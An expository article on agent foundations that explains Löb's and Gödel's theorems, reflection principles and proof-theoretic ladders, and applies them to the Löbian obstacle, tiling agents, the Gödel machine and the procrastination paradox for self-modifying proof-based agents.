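# Agents and environments that reason in formal systems of different strength

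## Proof systems, trust and what it means for one to be stronger

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. In some of its models, an agent is a program that acts only on what it can prove from a fixed list of axioms. Such an agent often has to reason about another party that also reasons, such as a successor it is about to build, an opponent that can read its source code, or a predictor that has already forecast its choice. The other party's axioms may be weaker than the agent's, the same, or stronger. Their relative strength matters because mathematical logic places strict limits on what one system of axioms can prove about another.

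Most of those limits come from two theorems, published by Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955. Löb's theorem comes up so often in this field that Patrick LaVictoire wrote a technical report explaining why, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley announced in *New report* (2015). He says the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

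### Systems, proofs and numbers

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. A computer must be able to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule, so it can also tell whether a list of sentences is a proof. The notation T ⊢ φ means that the system T proves the sentence φ.

The system that matters most here is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, the usual axioms for the natural numbers. In Tanaka's *Logic and Foundations* (2025) it has eight simple axioms for successor, addition, multiplication and order (x + 0 = x is typical), and then the one that gives PA its power, induction:

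φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)) → ∀x φ(x)

By induction, if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all numbers have it. Induction is a scheme with one axiom for each formula, so PA has infinitely many axioms. A computer can still recognise each of them.

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with choice, or ZFC, is far stronger than PA. Statements about numbers can be translated into statements about sets, and ZFC proves the translation of everything that PA proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that ZFC is more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, while ZFC without its axiom of infinity is only about as strong as PA. Because the axiom of infinity gives ZFC the set of all natural numbers, ZFC can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, then prove that PA's axioms are true and that PA's rules derive only truths from truths.

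In the simplest sense, a system T is stronger than a system U if T proves everything U proves and something more. Some pairs of systems are not comparable, because each proves something the other does not.

For one system to prove things about another, or about itself, sentences and proofs have to be represented as numbers, so Gödel gave every string of symbols a code number. "The number m codes a proof in T of the sentence with code n" is then a relation between numbers that a computer can check, and PA has a formula for it. Putting "there is an m such that" in front of this formula gives the provability predicate. The sentence □_T φ is the arithmetical sentence expressing that φ has a proof in T, and □ without a subscript means provability in PA. If ⊥ is an absurdity such as 0 = 1, then ¬□_T ⊥ expresses that T is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction.

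Sentences of arithmetic differ in how they can be checked. A Σ1 statement, such as □φ, has the form "some number passes this computable test". A Π1 statement has the form "every number passes this computable test". Examples are that a program never halts, that a bad event never happens, and that PA is consistent. A true Σ1 statement has a finite witness, and a system with even a little arithmetic can replay the computation that checks it. *Back to Basics* (Smith, 2009) proves that every true Σ1 sentence is a theorem of Q, which is roughly PA without induction. There is no such guarantee for true Π1 sentences, and checking their cases one by one would never end.

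The theorems below need only three facts about the provability predicate, known as the derivability conditions. These conditions hold for PA and for every stronger system with a computable list of axioms.

- P1: if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- P2: PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- P3: PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because a proof is a finite witness. P2 holds because we can join a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and add ψ as the last line. P3 is P1 carried out inside PA, and proving it takes the most work. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts the full argument at about a dozen pages. P3 is a special case of the fact that PA proves σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ, which will matter later.

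### Consistent but wrong

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. PA does not prove ¬□⊥, and ZFC does not prove the corresponding sentence about ZFC.

The second incompleteness theorem does not put the consistency of PA in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the theorem concerns what can be derived in one particular system and leaves open whether people can establish its consistency in some other way. ZFC, for example, proves that PA is consistent. A system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the statement that it is consistent. The theorem matters when one system has to prove another consistent, because if ZFC cannot prove ZFC consistent, no weaker system can either.

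The theorem also yields a consistent system that proves a falsehood. The system is PA with the added axiom □⊥, "PA is inconsistent". If it led to a contradiction, PA would prove the negation of that axiom, which is the consistency of PA, and Gödel's theorem rules that out. But the axiom is false. The system proves that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, although it also proves of each particular number that it does not code such a proof.

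Logicians call a system sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, but PA + □⊥ shows that the converse fails. Still, every Π1 theorem of a consistent system that contains Q is true. If the system proved a false Π1 statement, some number would fail the test, and the system would also prove that failure by replaying the computation, contradicting itself. The simplest false statements it can prove are therefore claims of existence, such as the claim that there is a proof of 0 = 1.

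### Löb's theorem

One might hope that PA proves at least the scheme □φ → φ, "if PA proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem shows how little of it PA can prove:

If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, and Löb's theorem showed that it is. The proof parallels Curry's paradox, which appears to prove any claim from a sentence such as "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Löb's proof replaces truth with provability, which makes the argument valid.

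We also need the diagonal lemma: for every formula F(x), there is a sentence S such that PA proves that S holds if and only if F holds of the code of S. We apply it to the formula "if x is provable, then A". Each line below is a theorem of PA.

1. S ↔ (□S → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(S → (□S → A)), from one half of line 1 by P1.
3. □S → □(□S → A), from line 2 by P2.
4. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 3 by P2.
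5. □S → □□S, by P3.
6. □S → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □A → A, the assumption of the theorem.
8. □S → A, from lines 6 and 7.
9. S, from line 8 and the other half of line 1.
10. □S, from line 9 by P1.
11. A, from lines 8 and 10.

The assumption comes in only at line 7. Everything before it holds for any sentence A whatever.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is ⊥. The sentence ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, so if PA proved it, PA would prove ⊥. Conversely, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that Löb's theorem for A is Gödel's second theorem for PA + ¬A. If PA proves □A → A, then PA + ¬A proves ¬□A. But ¬□A amounts to the consistency of PA + ¬A, because a contradiction from ¬A is a proof of A. So PA + ¬A proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is then inconsistent, so PA proves A.

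For any particular number n and sentence φ, PA proves "if n codes a PA proof of φ, then φ". This is because φ is a theorem of PA if n does code such a proof, and PA proves that n does not code one otherwise. But unless φ is a theorem, PA does not prove "if some number codes a PA proof of φ, then φ". An agent that reasons in PA can therefore act on every proof it holds, but it cannot derive the general statement that whatever PA proves is true. It needs that statement to rely on proofs that somebody else will find later.

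### Reflection principles

A statement of the form "if T proves φ, then φ" is a reflection principle for T. In this subject, "trust" means that one system proves another's reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, no consistent system of this kind trusts itself, but a different system may trust it. Versions of the reflection principle differ greatly in strength.

The version for individual sentences is the scheme □_T φ → φ, which has one axiom for each sentence φ. It has to be a scheme because the single sentence "everything T proves is true" would need a definition of truth, and a consistent system cannot define truth for its own language.

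The version with a free variable is

∀x(□_T φ(x) → φ(x)), for each formula φ(x),

where the x inside the box stands for the numeral of the number in question. If T proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, each by a proof of its own, this version delivers "φ holds of every number". The single-sentence version does not. From here on, "full reflection" means the version with a free variable, for all formulas.

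Reflection can also be restricted to a class of formulas, and for Π1 sentences it is equivalent to consistency. Reflection implies consistency because 0 = 1 counts as a Π1 sentence, and "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is just the consistency of T. For the converse, suppose T is consistent and proves a Π1 sentence π. If π were false, ¬π would be a true Σ1 sentence, so T would also prove ¬π, contradicting its consistency. Hence π is true. PA can carry out this argument for any T that contains PA, because PA proves σ → □_T σ for every Σ1 sentence σ.

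*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) states the equivalence along with a related one, that reflection for Σ1 statements amounts to 1-consistency, meaning that T proves no false Σ1 sentence. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) gives the general pattern, in which reflection for a class of sentences is equivalent to consistency whenever every true negation of a sentence in the class is provable under the notion of provability being used.

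Many safety properties are Π1, such as "the machine never does X". To rely on another system's theorems of this form, an agent only needs to know that the system is consistent. A promise that something will eventually happen is Σ1, and consistency is not enough to make theorems of that form reliable, as PA + □⊥ shows.

### Two ladders

No consistent system proves its own consistency, but one can add the missing statement as an axiom. The resulting system is stronger but still can't prove *its* own consistency, so one can repeat the step. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines the consistency ladder by taking PA+0 to be PA and PA+(n+1) to be PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. In box notation, PA+1 adds ¬□⊥, PA+2 adds ¬□□⊥, and each later axiom has one more box.

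If a program ignores its input and always returns "defect", PA proves that the program defects. But PA cannot prove that it has no proof of the program cooperating, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, and PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. PA+1 can rule this out, so it proves that PA has no such proof. In general, PA proves no sentence of the form "PA does not prove φ", so an agent whose decision depends on proving such a sentence has to reason in PA+1 or above.

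The soundness ladder adds more at each step than the consistency ladder. T(0) is some base system T, and T(n+1) is T(n) together with full reflection for T(n). Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, build it on ZFC and note that every rung is consistent if ZFC plus a strongly inaccessible cardinal (one so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists) is consistent. Over PA, the first step up this ladder already gives a system stronger than every finite rung of the consistency ladder. If □□⊥ held, reflection would give □⊥ and then ⊥, so this system proves ¬□□⊥. The same argument works for any number of boxes.

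Neither ladder has to stop after the finite steps. Ordinals continue the counting past 0, 1, 2, … with ω, then ω+1, ω+2, and later ω·2, ω^2, ω^ω and beyond. The system at a limit such as ω is the union of all earlier systems, and the next system adds consistency or reflection for that union. Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939. Formulating "stage ω is consistent" requires a program that lists the axioms of stage ω, and he found that different programs for the same list can lead to different theorems one stage up.

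Turing used this to show that every true Π1 sentence φ is provable at stage ω+1, given the right program. The program lists the axioms of the finite stages while testing φ on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and adds the axioms of stage ω+1 if it finds a counterexample. Since φ is true, it never finds one, and the list is that of the ordinary stage ω. Stage ω+1 proves that stage ω is consistent. It also proves that if φ were false, stage ω would contain stage ω+1, and would therefore prove its own consistency and be inconsistent. So stage ω+1 proves φ. The derivation is valid, but nobody learns from it whether φ holds, because recognising the program as a listing of the ordinary stage ω requires knowing that φ is true.

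Turing conjectured that single-sentence reflection, repeated far enough, proves every true sentence of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962 and showed that full reflection does prove them all, within ω^(ω^(ω+1)) steps. Pakhomov and colleagues have since found how many steps are necessary. A Π_k sentence has k alternating blocks of quantifiers, beginning with "for all". Every true Π_{2n+1} sentence can be proved along some ordering of length ω^n + 1, but some true Π_{2n} sentence cannot be proved along any ordering of length ω^n or less. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) calls the epistemic significance of these results limited, as Feferman did, because the programs in his proof encode the answers much as Turing's did. An agent cannot use reflection to learn every arithmetic truth, since it has no means of picking out the right programs.

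### Goodstein's theorem

Goodstein's theorem, a result about whole numbers, shows how far apart the two ladders are. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents, and their exponents in turn, also written in base 2. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in base 3 in the same way, every 3 is replaced with a 4, 1 is subtracted, and so on. Starting from 4 = 2^2, the next term is 3^3 − 1 = 26. In base 3, 26 is 3^2·2 + 3·2 + 2, so the term after it is 4^2·2 + 4·2 + 2 − 1 = 41, followed by 60 and 83. The theorem is that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The sequence that starts at 4 takes a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

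The proof, which Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, sets out along with its history, puts ω in place of the base. The sequence 4, 26, 41, 60 turns into

ω^ω, ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω^2·2 + ω·2.

Changing the base leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 lowers it. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the numbers must reach 0. All these ordinals are below ε0, the smallest ordinal greater than all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

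This argument works in PA for each particular starting number, but not for all starting numbers at once. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Goodstein's theorem is not provable in PA, and Adam Cichon gave a shorter proof the next year using rates of growth. A computable function is provably total in a system if the system proves that some program for it halts on every input. A certain fast-growing function eventually exceeds every function that is provably total in PA. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) explains that this function therefore cannot be provably total in PA. Cichon showed how to compute it, by elementary means, from the number of steps that Goodstein sequences take, so if PA proved that every Goodstein sequence ends, it would also prove this function total, which is impossible.

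No step of the consistency ladder helps here, because each of its axioms is a true Π1 sentence. Freund (2020), in *A mathematical commitment without computational strength*, recalls why such axioms add no new provably total functions. Suppose that PA together with a true Π1 sentence π proves that a program halts on every input. We can change the program so that it also searches for a counterexample to π and halts if it finds one. PA alone proves that the new program always halts, because the old program halts if π is true and the search succeeds if π is false. Since π is true, the search never succeeds, and the new program computes the same function as the old one. So PA+1, PA+2 and all the rest have exactly the same provably total functions as PA, and none of them proves Goodstein's theorem.

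A single step of full reflection does prove it. Let G(m) be the Σ1 statement that the sequence from m reaches 0. For each m, the ordinals stay below a tower of ω's whose height is computable from m. PA proves induction up to each fixed tower, so it proves G(m). PA also proves that this proof construction works for every m, so it proves ∀m □G(m). Full reflection then gives ∀m G(m). Freund cites Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy's general result that full reflection over PA is equivalent to induction up to ε0.

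That last step needed the free variable, because single-sentence reflection would not have been enough, even for all sentences. If PA proves φ, then it already proves the instance □φ → φ. Otherwise, ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence that implies the instance. So single-sentence reflection never adds more to PA than true Π1 sentences would. The same reasoning applies at each higher stage, which makes Goodstein's theorem a counterexample to Turing's conjecture.

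### An agent that acts on proofs

The simplest proof-based agent has a system T, a goal and a default action. It searches for a proof in T that some action achieves the goal. If it finds one, it takes that action; otherwise it takes the default. Fallenstein and Soares use a version with expected utilities. After an observation, a component called the suggester proposes an action, together with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of a fallback policy, which may be as cautious as "do nothing". A simple checker checks the proof, and the agent takes the action only if the proof is valid, so the suggester may be clever and unreliable.

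They concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They defend the model because proofs are a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of other programs, and because they expect similar problems in frameworks that do not use proofs. This expectation is a conjecture that has to be tested for each design.

If T is sound, the agent does at least as well as its fallback, but consistency alone does not guarantee this. For example, PA + □⊥ is consistent, but its added axiom falsely states that PA is inconsistent. An agent with these axioms might be offered a trade in which it gives up a sure reward now for a larger one, due when a machine searching through the proofs of PA finds a contradiction. The agent proves that the machine will find one, so it accepts the trade and waits forever. Adding axioms lets the agent justify more actions and vouch for more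 of the parties it deals with, but the guarantee holds only if the added axioms are also true.

The argument that the agent does well assumes that whatever T proves is true. People can assert this from outside T, but a consistent agent cannot prove it. This is harmless while the agent acts alone, but it becomes a problem, called the Löbian obstacle, when the agent has to decide whether to build a successor that works in the same way. Similar problems arise with any other party whose behaviour depends on proofs.

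How far an agent can trust another party's proofs depends on how their axioms compare. If the other party's axioms are weaker, the agent may be able to prove a reflection principle for them, as PA+1 does for the Π1 theorems of PA and ZFC does for everything PA proves. If both parties have the same axioms, Löb's theorem rules out general trust, although it also makes it possible to prove that two programs will cooperate when each is written to cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will. If the other party's axioms are stronger, that party may act on theorems the agent cannot derive. When those stronger axioms include the consistency of the agent's own, the agent cannot even prove that they are consistent.

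## Why a proof-based agent can vouch only for a weaker successor

An agent that acts only on proofs may get the chance to replace itself with an improved version. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) asked when such an agent could approve a successor much like itself, which could then approve another, and so on. They called this tiling because the design repeats from one agent to the next. The most direct way to set up such an agent runs into the Löbian obstacle.

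### The parent's argument

The agent has a goal G and reasons in a system T. It takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T of the sentence Safe(b), which states that if the agent takes b, then either G comes about or nothing important changes. If it finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing. Building another agent is one of the actions it can consider.

Suppose the successor follows the same rule using a system T′. Before building it, the parent must prove in T that building it is safe. The natural argument has five lines.

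1. The successor takes an action b only if it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T′.
2. If T′ proves Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true.
3. So every action that the successor takes either brings about G or changes nothing of importance.
4. If the successor takes no action, nothing of importance changes.
5. So building the successor is safe.

The parent can establish lines 1 and 4 by reading the successor's source code, given a description of the environment. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and line 5 from lines 3 and 4. Line 2 is a reflection principle for T′. The parent cannot establish it by reading code, because it depends on what T can prove about T′.

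People readily accept line 2. In the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein points out that the designers trust the agent's system, or they would have given it a different one. It seems reasonable that the agent should trust it too.

### Why the parent cannot just look ahead

The parent would not need line 2 if it could work out the successor's action in advance. It could run the successor's program, see the action, and check the accompanying proof. If T′ is the same system as T, any proof the successor finds is also a proof in the parent's system. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when the parent has to rely on proofs it has not seen.

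But a parent that could do this would have little use for a successor. In a 2015 MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares argue that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so a parent has to reason about such a successor abstractly. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The article *Vingean reflection* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe it would play to win.

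For proof-based agents, the principle means that the parent may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers. It may prove that *every* action the successor takes has some property, as in lines 1 and 3, but it may not first compute which action the successor will take. Fallenstein and Soares add that the usual framework of expected utility maximisation does not satisfy this principle.

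### The argument with expected utilities

The argument can be stated more exactly for Fallenstein and Soares's suggester–verifier agent, in which an untrusted suggester proposes an action with a proof and a simple checker decides whether to accept it. The agent treats its later versions as an ordinary part of the environment. An action includes both what the agent does to the outside world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the state it leaves its own program in. Rewriting itself is therefore an ordinary action, and leaving its program alone counts as rewriting itself into an identical agent.

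EU(o, a) is the expected utility of action a after observation o. The agent has a definition of this function in the language of set theory and never needs to calculate its values. The agent also has a fallback policy f. Suppose action a would install a successor with policy π′ and its own fallback policy f′. The checker accepts a if the suggester supplies a proof in T that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

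After action a, the successor makes observation o′ with probability P′(o′), and EU′ is the expected utility from then on. The constant c accounts for the chance that something interrupts the machine's normal operation, so that it never observes and acts.

1. EU(o, a) = c + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)), where the sum is over all observations o′.
2. c + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
3. For every o′, either π′(o′) = f′(o′), or T′ proves that EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).
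4. If T′ proves an inequality of this kind, the inequality is true.
5. So EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)) for every o′.
6. So EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

Line 1 describes what the action does. Line 2 is the assumption that installing the successor and then using its fallback would be at least as good as using the parent's own fallback. Line 3 follows from the successor's source code, since its checker rejects any action that lacks a valid proof. The parent doesn't need to know anything about the successor's suggester, which may be far cleverer than its own. As before, every line is fine except line 4, which is the reflection principle for T′.

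### Which successors a parent can approve

A parent that reasons in T can approve a successor that reasons in T′ if T proves the reflection principle for T′. ZFC proves this principle for PA, so a parent that reasons in ZFC can approve a successor that reasons in PA.

If T′ is T itself, line 4 requires T to vouch for its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove outright, for every observation and every possible action, that the action is at least as good as the new fallback. As Fallenstein and Soares remark, this would make the new fallback the worst possible policy. The diagonal lemma lets one write down a system that extends ZFC and has its own reflection principle among its axioms, but that system is inconsistent. An agent using it could find a proof for every action, so its checker would not rule out any of them.

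A parent that reasons in T also cannot approve a stronger successor by this argument if it can prove that the successor's system, T′, contains T. If T proved the reflection principle for T′, it would prove both that every theorem of T is a theorem of T′ and that every theorem of T′ is true. T would then prove its own reflection principle, which was already ruled out. The infinite chains of theories described later avoid this problem by using systems for which the parent cannot prove the inclusion.

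An identical successor is as reliable as its parent. But the parent cannot prove that its own system is reliable, so it refuses even to move the same program to faster hardware and takes its fallback action instead.

Fallenstein told MIRI that agents that reason with probabilities would probably not escape the difficulty, because Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, along with Turing's halting problem and Tarski's theorem on truth, and similar arguments apply to simple ways of reasoning with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong took a different view the same year. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits him with observing that this particular obstacle does not arise for agents that reason probabilistically, although he did not show that such agents tile.

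### Seven rewrites and then none

A parent can vouch for its successor by giving it a weaker system from the soundness ladder. Fallenstein and Soares take ZFC as T(0) and start an agent at T(7). Since T(7) includes full reflection for T(6), the agent can approve a successor that uses T(6), which can approve one that uses T(5), and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is at T(0), where it can still act on its own proofs but can't use this argument to approve another successor. An agent at T(7) also can't use the argument to justify staying at T(7) for another round, because its later self counts as a successor with the same system.

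The number seven is arbitrary. An agent that starts at T(10^12) can justify a trillion rewrites. One that starts at T(ω) does not have to fix the number in advance, but its first successor must use T(n) for some definite n, which allows at most n further rewrites. From T(ω·2) the agent can go to some T(ω+n), step down to T(ω), and then choose a new number. Higher ordinals allow more such choices, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every such chain of successors ends.

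A trillion rewrites might be enough in practice. A worse problem is that later agents get weaker axioms, even though they are supposed to be more capable. Suppose T(0) is PA. A parent at T(1) can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, so it can accept a bet that pays out when the sequence from some number reaches 0, even if a stranger will choose the number later. Its successor, which reasons in PA, can prove this only for each number separately, so it has to decline the bet.

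If T(0) is ZFC, the agent would hardly notice the loss in ordinary mathematics. It mainly loses the ability to trust other agents. An agent at T(6) can vouch for the proofs of a stranger who uses T(5), but its descendant at T(3) cannot vouch for the same stranger's proofs. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution particularly satisfactory.

### Two repairs that fail

One might try to build the trust in successors into the definition of an acceptable action. Let an action be acceptable if it is safe, or if there is a proof that it is acceptable. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula ψ for which T proves

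ψ(b) ↔ Safe(b) ∨ □_T ψ(b).

An agent that used this equivalence would approve any action, however harmful. One half of the equivalence is □_T ψ(b) → ψ(b), so by Löb's theorem T proves ψ(b). The derivation never uses Safe(b), so it works for every action b. The agent could therefore pass responsibility down a line of successors even if none of them ever found a real proof of safety.

Another attempt allows any finite number of levels of proof. The agent may take action b if Safe(b) holds or if □_T^k Safe(b) holds for some k ≥ 1, meaning that T proves Safe(b), or T proves that T proves it, and so on. Anyone who believes that T is sound should accept this rule, since a proof at any level means that the action is safe.

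When a parent considers a successor that follows this rule, the parent knows that the successor will have a proof in T that b is acceptable. To meet its own condition, the parent needs an actual number of levels at which a proof of Safe(b) exists. But a proof that such a number exists need not provide one, as PA + □⊥ shows. Even if the successor has proved only the part about levels, "for some k ≥ 1, □_T^k Safe(b)", the parent has to get from a proof of this Σ1 statement to its truth, which again requires a reflection principle for T. If T proved the required instance of this principle, then by Löb's theorem it would already prove that the number of levels exists, whether b is safe or not.

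### The Gödel machine

The obstacle also affects an older design. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. The searcher produces candidate programs together with proofs. The machine runs a candidate when the searcher proves that running it now has higher utility than continuing the search.

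Schmidhuber proves that such a rewrite is globally optimal in a particular sense. Continuing the search would leave the machine free to adopt any better rewrite it found later, so a proof that it is better to switch now already accounts for those alternatives. The proof also covers all the rewrites that will follow from this one, because the utility function concerns the machine's whole future. He therefore holds that all the levels of reasoning about self-modification collapse into one.

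His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Consistency is enough when a finite computation could determine which option has the higher utility, but otherwise the axioms must be sound.

The theorem applies once the machine has found a suitable proof, and Fallenstein and Soares doubt that it often will. They describe a Gödel machine as a suggester–verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. If the candidate is another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the Löbian obstacle arises as before. The machine also cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the searcher could find a proof in favour of any program, and by luck that might be the best program possible. The machine would have to rule this out to prove that switching is better than continuing to search.

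Their conclusion that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than its fallback is too sweeping, as one of Schmidhuber's examples shows. He imagines an environment in which the highest reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly, while the initial program is busy with a long, unrewarded set-up phase. Here the machine can prove that no program the searcher might later find could make up for the missed presses.

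Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, but this is much less clear. A faster searcher helps if the rewrites it finds are good, but if the axioms were inconsistent, it might only find a disastrous rewrite sooner. He also offers a relaxed version of the machine, which accepts a change if it provably makes things no worse. This version can swap one piece of code for another that does exactly the same thing in the same time, but it still cannot prove that a successor's proofs are reliable.

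He acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove, and replies that humans could not do much in such cases either. This reply does not hold for the Löbian obstacle, because people who trust the machine's axioms have a good reason to accept an identical successor, but the machine cannot use that reason.

### Four wishes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want a solution that lets the agent complete the proof and also allows indefinite tiling, meaning that an agent can approve an endless series of successors of its own design without any weakening along the way. The descent from T(7) does not allow this.

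Another desired property is coherent quantified belief. If an agent knows that for every number n it can prove φ(n), it should believe that φ(n) holds for every n. PA fails to do this for Goodstein's theorem, and no consistent system of the kind considered here can fully have the property. Let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T". T can prove that, for every n, it proves φ(n). If n codes no such proof, a computation shows this, and if n did code one, T would be inconsistent and would prove everything. An agent with coherent quantified belief would conclude that no number codes such a proof, so T would prove its own consistency.

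Reflective trust is the goal that an agent be able to rely on its later conclusions as it relies on its present ones. Löb's theorem implies that an agent with a fixed formal system cannot have this trust for all sentences at once, so a solution has to limit the trust to some kinds of conclusion or use a weaker form of it.

The last goal is naturalistic trust. An agent and anything it builds are physical parts of the world. The agent should trust a successor because it reasons well, judged by the same standards the agent would apply to a machine it came across by chance. A special rule for trusting whatever the agent regards as "itself" would not meet this goal.

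### Is it enough to check each change?

Critics have objected that the problem comes from asking for too much. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it is safe, but an agent can choose modifications to itself that are easy to analyse. It could divide the states of the world into finitely many classes, list every transition between classes that the new program might cause, and check the resulting finite diagram. Engineers already verify quite complex systems in this way. The agent would refuse any change that did not come with a proof that it is safe.

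Fallenstein replies that the work on the obstacle began here. The agents described above already demand a proof for each change, and the argument doesn't depend on the undecidability of safety in general. When a change produces an agent that will make further changes, the proof has to cover those as well. The millionth agent in the line may rest on design principles that the first cannot understand, so the first cannot check it in detail. It can only argue that every agent in the line demands a proof before building a successor and therefore builds only safe ones. The critics use the same argument when they call their own proposal safe, and it assumes that what the agent proves is true.

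The objection is right about changes that the agent can prove will leave its behavior the same. If it replaces one sorting routine with another and has such a proof, it can conclude without a reflection principle that the new version is no worse than the old. But if the agent has to show that the new version will reach the goal or do no harm, it faces the same difficulty as before, and would face it even if it changed nothing.

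Instead of relying on proof, an agent could test its successors or run them in simulation. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want the risk of catastrophe not to accumulate with each rewrite, and each test leaves some new chance of error, whereas proofs from true axioms do not. Fallenstein told MIRI that, roughly, a risk below one in 100 billion at each step would be enough to give an agent a 99 percent chance of keeping its goals through billions of rewrites. Jacob Steinhardt proposed using martingales, statistical processes whose failures tend to occur together, so that the total risk stays bounded over very long periods. Fallenstein accepted that this would allow somewhat larger risks at some steps, but most steps would still require extreme confidence. A young agent also cannot simulate what its descendants will do with resources it does not have.

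When someone remarked that people change themselves all the time without proving any theorems, Fallenstein answered that such changes are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. This is a fair answer, but it supports the need for great confidence more than the need for proofs in one fixed system.

A more promising objection is that the parent only needs to check that the successor keeps the same rules, not prove that its actions are good. This can work if we separate external actions, which affect the world, from internal ones, which change the agent's program. An external action is acceptable if it achieves the goal. An internal action is acceptable if, afterwards, the agent will take only actions that it has proved to be acceptable. The agent can verify this by reading the new program, without having to conclude that what the new program proves is true. The definition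 also doesn't collapse like the formula ψ, because it doesn't mention provability for external actions.

This approach gives up naturalistic trust. The agent needs a boundary between itself and the world, and even plugging in a new processor crosses it. If the rules forbid some internal change, the agent might build an outside device that makes the change for it. Building a second agent or spreading itself over many computers counts as acting on the world, so the agent has to prove that good will come of it, which brings back the reflection principle.

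The boundary may still be worth having. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each modification, which makes it possible to prove properties of the system even as it changes. If a fixed checker that the program cannot alter verifies those proofs, the designers can show once, using whatever axioms they trust, that every accepted change preserves the property they care about. No agent in the chain has to repeat their argument unless it wants to replace the checker or build a new machine with its own checker.

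## When every system vouches for the next: the procrastination paradox

An agent that climbs down the soundness ladder runs out of successors because the ladder has a bottom rung. This would not happen if every agent in an endless line could fully trust the next, but such agents might never get anything done. Yudkowsky wrote up this problem in 2013 as the procrastination paradox.

### The button

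Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

Suppose the agent considers waiting. At the next step it will either press the button or wait again because it has a proof that somebody presses the button later. If what it proves is true, somebody presses the button in either case, so the agent waits. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent waits forever and nobody presses the button.

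The suggester–verifier agent can carry out this argument formally. Pressing is its fallback action and has utility 1. Waiting has the same utility as the agent's action at the next step, which we call N.

1. EU(wait) = EU(N).
2. Either N is pressing, or T proves that EU(N) ≥ EU(press).
3. If T proves that EU(N) ≥ EU(press), this is true.
4. So EU(N) ≥ EU(press).
5. So EU(wait) ≥ EU(press).

Line 5 is the theorem that the checker requires, so the agent waits. Line 3 is an instance of T's own reflection principle, and the other lines are harmless. If the agent always waits, line 1 only equates the value of waiting with itself, so that value could be 1 or 0. The correct value is 0, but line 3 excludes it.

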